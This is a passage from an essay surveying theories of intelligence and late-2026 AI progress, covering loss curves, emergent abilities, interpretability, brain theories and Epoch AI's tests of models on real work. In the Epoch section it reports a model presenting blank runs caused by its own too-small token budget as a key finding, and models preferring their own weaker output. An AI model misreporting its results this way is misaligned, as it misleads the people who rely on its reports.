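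According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. These losses are on a different scale from Chinchilla's. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Their estimates use 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

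The figures track ability less neatly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models improved greatly. Some of the apparent pattern could also come from the measurement, because the sample is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

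Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose 2020 work helped to establish scaling laws, answered with data of his own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these comparisons from Kaplan's post, with scores on Anthropic's version of a single capability scale:

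| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cautions that the testers did not run every model with the same settings, so small differences mean little. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

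Even without reinforcement learning, a loss is an average over many kinds of text, so two models with the same loss can have different strengths, and a drop of 0.1 doesn't show what improved. Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could link a loss of 0.76 to breakthroughs in mathematics only after it had a model with that loss. Its forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify a particular ability, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

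### Sudden abilities and smooth curves

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore fail to predict it. For example, GPT-3's smaller versions got almost no arithmetic questions right, but a version with 13 billion parameters did much better than chance.

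Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, each digit is equally hard, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its chance of getting one digit right is p, its score is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
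|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many sudden improvements became gradual.

This explains how a smooth improvement can look like a jump, and it gives forecasters something to measure before the jump. The jump still matters because a bank cannot use a sum with one wrong digit, and an attacker who needs ten steps to break into a computer gains little from completing nine. Forecasters would also have to know in advance which steps a task involves and how quickly each will improve. That may be easy for addition, but nobody has such a list of steps for proving a new theorem.

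More recently, researchers have tried to predict scores directly. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2025), Akshita Bhagia and colleagues trained a series of small models with about 1 per cent of the computation used to train two larger ones. They first predicted each large model's loss on the correct answers to a task and then used that loss to predict the model's accuracy. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within 2 percentage points for both models. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points.

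Those are useful forecasts, but the larger models had only 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the tests already existed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier results and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could also change the trend completely.

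Researchers can sometimes predict how well a model will do on a known test by training smaller models of the same kind. This method does not cover tasks that no small model can do at all, and a theory of intelligence should predict performance on those too.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's parameters and internal activity to try to find the algorithms that training has produced. In Marr's terms, they study the network at the algorithmic level.

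Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. They found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with rules from trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Nobody had programmed the network to do this. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones, and then, after much more training, it suddenly began to get the new ones right. Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could see that it had been growing gradually for some time before the test score jumped. The score rose sharply when the network got rid of the memorised answers.

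This explains generalisation, though only in a very small case. It shows what Alice's list of routes and Beth's map might look like inside one network, and how the map can replace the list. It also suggests that researchers could detect some abilities before they affect test scores. However, Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for only because they had already analysed the inner workings of a fully trained network. Simon and colleagues note that interpretability still relies mostly on human judgement and has few general laws.

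Singular learning theory offers one possible law for such changes. It builds on work by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and applies to an ideal learner that considers all possible parameter settings. After n examples, the learner prefers the kind of solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

L is the solution's loss per example, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. For ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. For neural networks, λ is usually much smaller because many changes to the parameters leave the output the same.

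Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. The learner selects the simple solution until it has been trained on about 20,000 examples. After that, the complex solution's better fit outweighs its extra complexity, so the learner switches abruptly even though the amount of data grows steadily.

Zhongtian Chen and colleagues looked for such changes in a tiny network that had to store several features in two dimensions (*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, 2023). Its possible solutions included regular polygons, with one feature at each corner. During training, the network tended to stay near one arrangement for a while and then move quickly to another with a lower loss and a higher λ, much as the theory suggests.

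The formula predicts a sudden change from measurable quantities, but L and λ are properties of solutions, so researchers have to find the solutions before they can compare them. They can do this for clock arithmetic or polygons. For a large language model, they do not have a list of the solutions it might move to next, and gradient descent may not behave like the ideal learner. Neither approach can yet predict a new ability in a frontier model, but both show what kind of knowledge a prediction would need.

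### Better algorithms

Forecasters often predict future abilities from a simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. Kaplan's December 2026 post gives a strong reason to doubt this method. He writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of the computation used to train them had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

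If algorithms did not change, training with more compute would reduce loss by a fairly predictable amount. But the constants A, B, a and b describe one way of building and training a network, and a better method changes them. Researchers then have to fit the scaling law again, just as the table of steam engines would need new measurements for a new kind of engine.

Forecasts could also include the rate of algorithmic progress, but estimates of it vary widely. Ho and colleagues calculate that the training computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of a factor of three for pretraining alone, and finds factors of 16 to 60 for models catching up to a level others have already reached. These figures measure somewhat different things, but simply projecting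 them forward would mean that a training run of fixed size in two years would match one using 9 to 3,600 times as much computation today.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. If this holds for larger models, a theory of networks and learning rules alone would leave out the larger source of progress in pretraining.

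Small training runs may not show how well a method will work at full size, because some improvements work better at larger sizes. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, so they would have missed most of such a design's benefit. To know what a new method will do at full size, engineers need either a theory of why it works or a computer large enough to try it.

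## Do theories of brains and evolution supply what is missing?

People are the only case of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, so their brains are an obvious place to look for an explanation. But people also have bodies, emotions and long childhoods, and studying people alone does not show which of these a general intelligence must have. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) calls this working from "a sample of one".

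Language models might be a second case of general intelligence, if the *Nature* comment was right that AGI already exists. But they learned from text that people wrote, so they may share a trait with us only because they copied it.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle says, roughly, that brains minimise surprise. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), which is large when the brain's internal model gives o a low probability. To calculate it, the brain would have to add up every possible cause of o, which is usually impractical. According to the principle, the brain instead minimises the free energy

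F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here s is a possible state of the world, q(s) is how strongly the brain believes in it, and p(o, s) is the probability the internal model gives to that state and the observation together. E_q means the average over states, weighted by q. As Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, explains, F equals the surprise plus a penalty for holding any belief other than the one Bayes' rule gives. (Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.)

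Suppose you hear a crash at night. You thought there was a 90 per cent chance that only the cat was downstairs and a 10 per cent chance that a burglar was. The cat causes a crash on 10 per cent of nights, and a burglar would cause one 90 per cent of the time. Each explanation then has a joint probability of 0.09, and the surprise is −ln 0.18, or about 1.71. If you keep your original belief, F is

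0.9 ln(0.9/0.09) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.09) ≈ 2.08

If you switch to 50–50, as Bayes' rule requires, F falls to 1.71, the lowest it can go.

Perception lowers F by improving beliefs, and action lowers it by changing what the brain observes. In active inference, a part of the theory, an agent chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy. This favours actions that bring information, such as turning on the light, and outcomes that the agent treats as probable. Goals are therefore expectations, so a person puts on a coat because they expect to be warm. Gershman points out that bad outcomes can be probable too, as when someone born into poverty is likely to go without basic goods. The theory has to assume that evolution made us believe that harmful states are unlikely, because ancestors who spent much time in them had fewer descendants. If these built-in probabilities always match what an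 agent wants, the theory is ordinary decision theory in another notation.

The main criticism is that the principle is too general to predict much. If q can be any belief, minimising F gives the same answers as Bayes' rule, so no experiment could distinguish the two. The best-known idea associated with the principle is predictive coding, in which higher brain regions send predictions down and lower regions send errors back up. Gershman says predictive coding has ample experimental support, but shows that it follows from the principle only with extra assumptions about the internal model, the shape of beliefs and the method of minimising F. If predictive coding were wrong, a supporter could give up one of those assumptions and keep the principle.

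Friston and colleagues agree that the principle itself is not falsifiable. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), they compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which you can use to simulate a particular throw of a ball but not to learn how to throw one. On this view, experiments can test only the specific models that people build with the principle.

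The comparison is too favourable to the free energy principle. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) notes that physicists can derive how a system will move once they have specified its action. But the free energy principle in its most general form makes no specific predictions about how a system will change, according to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021). The mathematics also assumes that the system is in a steady state, which is only approximately true of animals because they age and die.

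A theory of intelligence would also have to explain what an agent's internal model covers and how it learns, because these determine whether the agent can do one task or thousands. The principle specifies neither, so whoever applies it has to choose both.

### A thousand models of a coffee cup

Jeff Hawkins's much more specific theory of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the neocortex consists of many copies of one circuit, the cortical column. Mountcastle also proposed that a column's function depends mainly on its inputs. If he was right, evolution could have produced broad intelligence largely by copying a part that already worked.

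*A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) proposes that every cortical column learns complete models of objects. On the usual view, the first columns to receive a signal detect simple features such as edges, and only later regions recognise whole objects. Under the proposal, a column connected to a fingertip would store what the finger feels at each place on a coffee cup, so the brain would have hundreds or thousands of models of the same cup. Columns would also share information about what the object might be. According to *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026), this lets them identify an object together after one or a few sensations, while a column working alone would need several movements.

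*A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure* argues that a column must represent where on the cup a finger will be in order to predict what the finger will feel next. Hawkins and colleagues therefore predict that every column contains something like grid cells, neurons that track an animal's position in a room. The pattern of activity in one group of grid cells repeats across the floor, so a single group cannot identify a place. But if each group can distinguish 20 positions, ten groups whose patterns repeat at different spacings can together distinguish about 20¹⁰, or ten trillion.

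The evidence for this prediction is limited. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, describe grid cells that some of them had found in the touch and visual areas of the rat neocortex. But those cells tracked where the rat was in its enclosure, and the theory needs cells that track where a paw or an eye is on an object. The experiments did not establish whether the same cells also do that. The 2024 review *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* contradicts even the basic finding, reporting that nobody has recorded grid cells in rodents outside the entorhinal cortex, the region best known for them.

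The theory has had more success as a design for a machine. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tested Monty, the first AI system built on the theory, with 77 simulated household objects. Monty senses only a small patch of an object at a time. It keeps a list of guesses about what the object is, which way the object is turned and where on it the sensor is, and adjusts its confidence in each guess as the sensor moves. If a mug and a soup can both remain likely, it moves the sensor to where the mug's handle should be.

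After studying each object from 14 angles, Monty identified it correctly 98.6 per cent of the time from those angles and 93.0 per cent of the time from new ones. Its accuracy was still 73.1 per cent from new angles with noise added and every surface turned the same blue. This is good evidence that storing features by location helps a system learn shapes from little data.

Hawkins and colleagues also think that language and mathematics work this way, but Monty's results do not test this. Monty may need changes before it could handle either. According to *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026), it gathers the same evidence from a smooth part, a curve and an edge whether it senses them in that order or in reverse. But in language, order can change the meaning, as in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

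### A shared workspace

Global workspace theory is another account of how separate parts of a brain could work together. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness. In his account, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for a small shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. The smell of smoke, for example, can then affect attention, memory and movement at once. *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* makes the related proposal that parts of the cortex post what they have detected, and where, to a shared "blackboard" in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

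Later versions of Baars's theory predict a burst of widespread brain activity when a conscious experience changes. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of this theory and of a rival, published a test on 256 people. Activity in the front of the brain carried information about what people saw, as the theory predicts, but there was mostly no burst when an image disappeared.

In AI, Anirudh Goyal and colleagues reported in 2021 that a small shared workspace improved the performance of networks made of separate modules. But leading language models developed broad abilities even though nobody designed such a workspace into them. Unless training creates an equivalent, a workspace is useful for joining modules but not required for general intelligence.

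### What learners start with

The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that a human-like learner must start with some basic knowledge. In Bakshi's summary, this includes a sense of how objects and other minds behave, and an ability to build new ideas from familiar parts. If they are right, a machine that starts with such knowledge should need much less experience to learn.

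The agent in *AXIOM* (2025) combines active inference with built-in assumptions about objects. It assumes that a picture consists of separate objects, which move in simple ways, such as falling or bouncing, and only occasionally affect one another. Its developers compared it with two leading neural-network agents on ten simple video games, allowing 10,000 steps in each. Its average score was higher than both agents' scores in six games, tied with the better one in two, and lower than at least one of them in the other two. It used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for the larger of the other two agents.

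This supports Lake and colleagues' prediction, though the developers had designed the games around moving objects. It is weaker evidence for the free energy principle. Active inference gives the agent a bonus for actions that should teach it something. When the developers removed this bonus, average scores rose in eight of the ten games. Most of these gains were smaller than the variation between runs, but the bonus didn't help much overall.

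Designers of large models may not need to supply this knowledge by hand. GPT-6 Astra did well at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which rely on basic knowledge of objects and goals, and it presumably picked up that knowledge in training. A fast learner may still need such knowledge before it meets a new task, whether the knowledge was built in or learned.

### How much intelligence is in one head?

The theories discussed so far concern individual brains. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human intelligence depends on a "collective brain", because people copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. Bakshi reports that Henrich's evidence includes small, isolated populations that lost technologies their ancestors had, after the social networks that passed on the skills broke down.

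Henrich's argument complicates Yudkowsky and Soares's point about handaxes and nuclear reactors. People designed reactors with brains that had evolved in the Stone Age, but they could not have done so without thousands of years of accumulated writing, metalworking and mathematics. But culture explains only part of this, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn physics. Individual human brains also have an unusual capacity to absorb and extend what others know, which a theory of intelligence would have to explain.

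A theory of single agents also has to specify where the agent ends. An engineer with colleagues and a library can do things she could not do alone. Legg and Hutter's measure would treat the library as part of the environment. Hochberg (2024) argues in *A Theory of Intelligences* that technology and society are essential to a general theory, but admits that his framework is not yet readily testable.

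The same question arises for AI systems, since changing the harness can greatly increase an unchanged model's score. One solution would be to predict separately what an agent can do alone and how much it gains from particular tools and companions.

### Twenty-three proposed requirements

Bakshi, an attorney in New Delhi, tries to list what any general intelligence would need. The list draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and each entry must have support from at least two independent traditions. After merging overlapping candidates, Bakshi was left with 23, and examined these six in depth:

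| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Symbol grounding | Connecting words to things in the world, and not just to other words |
| Causal reasoning | Working out what an action would change, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Embodiment | Forming concepts through the experience of having a body |
| Cultural transmission | Inheriting, reinterpreting and adding to shared knowledge |
| Institutional intelligence | Taking part in rule-governed institutions such as courts |
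| Incentive compatibility | Dealing with others who have private information and conflicting aims |

Bakshi counts a trait as necessary, rather than merely human, only if a system without it could not master some substantial class of tasks, even with enough time and information. This is the right question, but researchers cannot answer it by studying people, because nobody can observe a person who never had a body or a culture. They have to imagine such a mind and judge whether it would fail. Bakshi concedes that the case for necessity is weaker for embodiment and social intelligence than for symbol grounding and causal reasoning.

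Bakshi's central claim is that none of the 23 conditions reduces to another, so no single advance can produce general intelligence. This extends a 1974 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Money, for instance, can be coins, paper or entries in a computer, so economists' laws about money do not translate into laws of physics. Bakshi argues similarly that a system could connect every word to the world and still not understand cause and effect.

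Even if this is right, two things that need separate explanations can have a common cause. Good food, for example, improves both a child's height and running speed. A single training method could likewise improve several of Bakshi's conditions.

Bakshi does make predictions that could settle this. One is that progress on symbol grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning. Bakshi would count this prediction as refuted if scores on the two correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of frontier models within a year. The general factor in AI models gives some reason to expect a high correlation, since tests in Ilić and Gignac's sample correlated slightly above 0.7 on average. But that sample mixed large and small models, and its tests did not separate symbol grounding from causal reasoning.

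### What recent AI results show

Bakshi's main example of progress failing to carry over was already out of date when the paper appeared in July 2026. After OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, similar models scored no more than about 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but by that July GPT-5.6 had largely solved ARC-AGI-2 as well. Both tests use the same kind of puzzle, so neither result is strong evidence about conditions as different as causal reasoning and taking part in a court.

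Capable machines that lack a human trait are more informative, because they can show that the trait is unnecessary for at least some tasks. Language models have solved open problems in mathematics without a body, although they learned their concepts from people who had bodies. Another of the 23 conditions requires a system to keep revising its internal model of the world as evidence arrives, and Bakshi does not count external notes toward meeting it. Frieder's competition entry learned unfamiliar games from its notes and the current conversation while its parameters stayed fixed. A system can therefore learn a short game without lasting changes to its parameters, though such changes may matter for work that takes months.

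Causal reasoning is different because machines seem to be acquiring it. Bakshi wrote that AI systems as of early 2026 do not truly reason about causes, but Astra wrote programs that predicted what its actions would do in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The games are deterministic, so rerunning an accurate program with a different move shows what would have happened. This is evidence against Bakshi's description of AI systems, but not against causal reasoning as a condition for intelligence. Richens and colleagues' theorem supports a version of that condition, because it implies that an agent that is reliable at long tasks must have learned what its actions do.

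AI systems also now contribute to culture, since mathematicians can build on theorems that models have proved. Bakshi had written that no deployed system took part in this process. But language models learned from human text, so their success does not show that a mind could become general without a culture to learn from. AlphaZero came closer to learning alone, by playing against itself, but its abilities were narrow.

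## Why are current AI systems strong at some tasks and weak at others?

By the end of 2026, AI systems had settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics but could not reliably write a research report that a small institute would publish. A theory of intelligence would have to explain both facts, and ideally someone could have used it to predict them.

### Famous proofs and rejected reports

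On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check each step. The next day independent mathematicians announced that the proof had passed several proof-checkers.

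The proof came at the end of six months of such results. Williams recounts that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and, a month later, released 706 significant results at once.

Few people expected such results so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Williams notes that a panel of skilled forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that another of these problems would be solved by the end of the year.

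The research organisation Epoch AI tried to hand its own work over to AI models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without help. Graders held the work to the standard they expect of human staff, so a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

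*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models performed at the level of a contractor.

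*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some failures from the October round, which used slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

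OpenAI has found similar unevenness in the agents that its own researchers use. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of assignments to write the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the trend doesn't measure changes in capability alone.

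In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. The figures above allow a rough check of this idea. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, an agent that completes 46 per cent of the three-hour tasks should complete 21 per cent (0.46 × 0.46) of the six-hour ones. The actual figure was 35 per cent. For March, the same calculation gives 5 per cent, compared with an actual 13 per cent. Failure therefore seems to depend on what a particular task demands and not only on its length, though researchers may also raise the success rate on long tasks by delegating the easier ones.

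### Answers that a computer can check

The most popular explanation starts with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. Software can check whether a Lean proof is valid or a program passes its tests, so a company can score millions of attempts without paying people to grade them.

Automatic checking also helps after training. If a model has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof on each try, 3,000 independent tries have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one proof, which the checker can then identify. A batch of 3,000 research reports might also contain a good one, but a person would have to read them to find it because no automatic checker can reliably judge their quality.

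If this explanation is right, progress should be fastest where a computer can grade the work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress. On three of them, which rely heavily on mathematics and programming, progress sped up when companies introduced models that reason at length. Those models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not speed up, though it had only about a year of data from before the change.

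WeirdML doesn't fit the explanation well, because a computer grades it too. Models get five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their training on such tight conditions. That is plausible, but it would mean that performance depends on which checkable tasks a company chooses to train on, not just on whether a task is checkable.

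Epoch's own tasks fit the explanation better. People have to grade them, and models did worst where the work called for judgement. OpenAI's results by type of task fit less well. Agents did three times as well at monitoring training runs as they did on the code that serves a model, even though engineers can run and time that code, while spotting trouble in a training run seems to depend more on judgement. Monitoring may simply be easier, but checkability wouldn't explain why.

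Checkability also cannot explain differences between models, because a task is equally checkable for all of them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on Epoch's software index. The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's work tasks also needs another explanation, such as differences in what each company trained its model to do.

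### What the training data covers

Models may do well on tasks that their training data covers thoroughly. If so, they should do worse when a task is made less familiar, even if it is no harder.

Epoch tested this with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that is nearly a decade old, and its sequel, which came out in 2026. Models have read much less about the sequel. At base difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of its runs of the original. Mantell and Stewart give these win rates for the hardest setting of each game:

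| Player | Original | Sequel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | 95% |

Astra did better at the sequel, the less familiar game, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so people did better too. One way to allow for this is to compare odds. The top players' odds of winning rose by a factor of 3.4, from about 5.7:1 to 19:1, while Astra's rose by a factor of 2.6, from about 0.20:1 to 0.54:1. Astra gained somewhat less than people did, as we would expect if knowing the original game had helped it there. The difference is small, and the human figures are only estimates.

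Whether training data coverage can explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on what "covers" means. Astra could read strategy guides for an old game, but Claude had no published proof to copy, so the proof contradicts the explanation if coverage means having seen the answer. The explanation fits if coverage means having seen the mathematics a proof draws on, since the training data includes a vast amount of mathematics. But the internet is also full of well-designed charts and good research reports, and models still struggle to produce them.

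A defender of the explanation could reply that people publish the final chart and discard the earlier drafts, so the data contains little about how to choose between drafts. This is reasonable, but it accounts for the result only after the fact. To predict how well a model will do on a task, researchers would need to measure how far the task lies from the training data before testing the model. Chollet's generalisation difficulty is such a measure in principle, but nobody can calculate it.

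Reading the proof might show how much of it was new. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that mathematicians value the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. But the writer Alberto Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. Until mathematicians understand the proof, it is poor evidence for or against the idea that models only recombine what they have read.

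### A missing mechanism

Current systems may lack a part that more practice and more text will not supply, such as a lasting memory or the ability to judge their own work. If a model prefers its own report to a better one, as in Epoch's tests, revising the report will do little to improve it.

If such a part is missing, models should fail at any task that requires it, whatever the subject, and their progress should stall before they reach perfect scores. There is little sign of a stall so far. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. The best average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65 per cent in October to 82 per cent in November, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

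However, average scores can rise even when models still lack part of what the tasks require. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be earning points on the easier requirements of each task. For example, models suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into runnable experiments. Scores might therefore keep rising for a while, then stop when only the requirements that depend on the missing part remain.

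A poor setup is also easy to mistake for a missing mechanism. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed almost unable to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, partly because its harness deleted its reasoning after every move.

The three explanations could all be partly true, and an experiment could help to separate them. Chart design has plenty of examples online but no automatic check. A company could pay people to grade a very large number of a model's charts and use the grades for reinforcement learning. If the lack of a checker is the main problem, the model should improve a great deal and keep improving. If the model cannot judge its own work for some deeper reason, its charts should get better for a while and then stop improving, however many grades it receives. If the main problem is coverage, adding records of designers' discarded drafts should help more than adding grades.

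Even if the result were clear, the explanations would still be far from making the kind of prediction that a general theory should make. Nobody could have used any of them to calculate in advance that agents would succeed at 79 per cent of one kind of task and 25 per cent of another.

### Learning from as little data as a child

A learner is data-efficient if it needs few examples to reach a given level of skill. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is some 270,000 times as many words.

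The comparison is slightly biased against the model, because the model also learns more than 100 languages and a good deal of law and medicine. Children also learn from seeing and touching things, though blind children learn to talk without sight.

Evolution also gives children a head start, but their genes can't hold nearly as much data as a language model's training text. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text would fill about 144 terabytes, almost 200,000 times as much. The genome could still contain an excellent inductive bias, because a good way of learning can be described in much less space than everything it will be used to learn.

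The Chinchilla formula gives a sense of how much better that bias would have to be. A child's 100 million words are about 130 million tokens. With that much data, the formula's last term, the loss due to limited data, is

410.7/(1.3 × 10⁸)^0.28 ≈ 2.2

For Chinchilla, the term was 0.163. If nothing else in the formula changed, the exponent would have to be about 0.42 instead of 0.28 for the term to be that low with a child's supply of text. These numbers are only illustrative, because this calculation extends the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to. But an explanation of data efficiency would have to derive numbers like these from a learner's design and starting assumptions before training.

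A general theory of intelligence would also have to explain how loss relates to skills. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people are worse at guessing the next token than even fairly small models. So children learn to hold a conversation without ever reaching a low loss, and a theory that explained only loss would not explain what they are good at.

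Once trained, the best language models can learn an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game in fewer actions than most successful human players. Systems trained only on ARC puzzles do much worse, even on the older ARC-AGI-1. An explanation would have to show how very inefficient initial training can produce a system that learns new tasks quickly, and for which kinds of task this works.

### Learning after training

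Continual learning means gaining new skills from experience without losing old ones. People do this throughout their lives, but a typical language model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, so it has to rely on the current conversation or on notes.

Epoch AI tested whether models learn from experience by having them repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. It found little evidence that they improved (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, 2026). The test dates from July, before GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned a game's rules and used them on later levels, but it only had to remember one short game.

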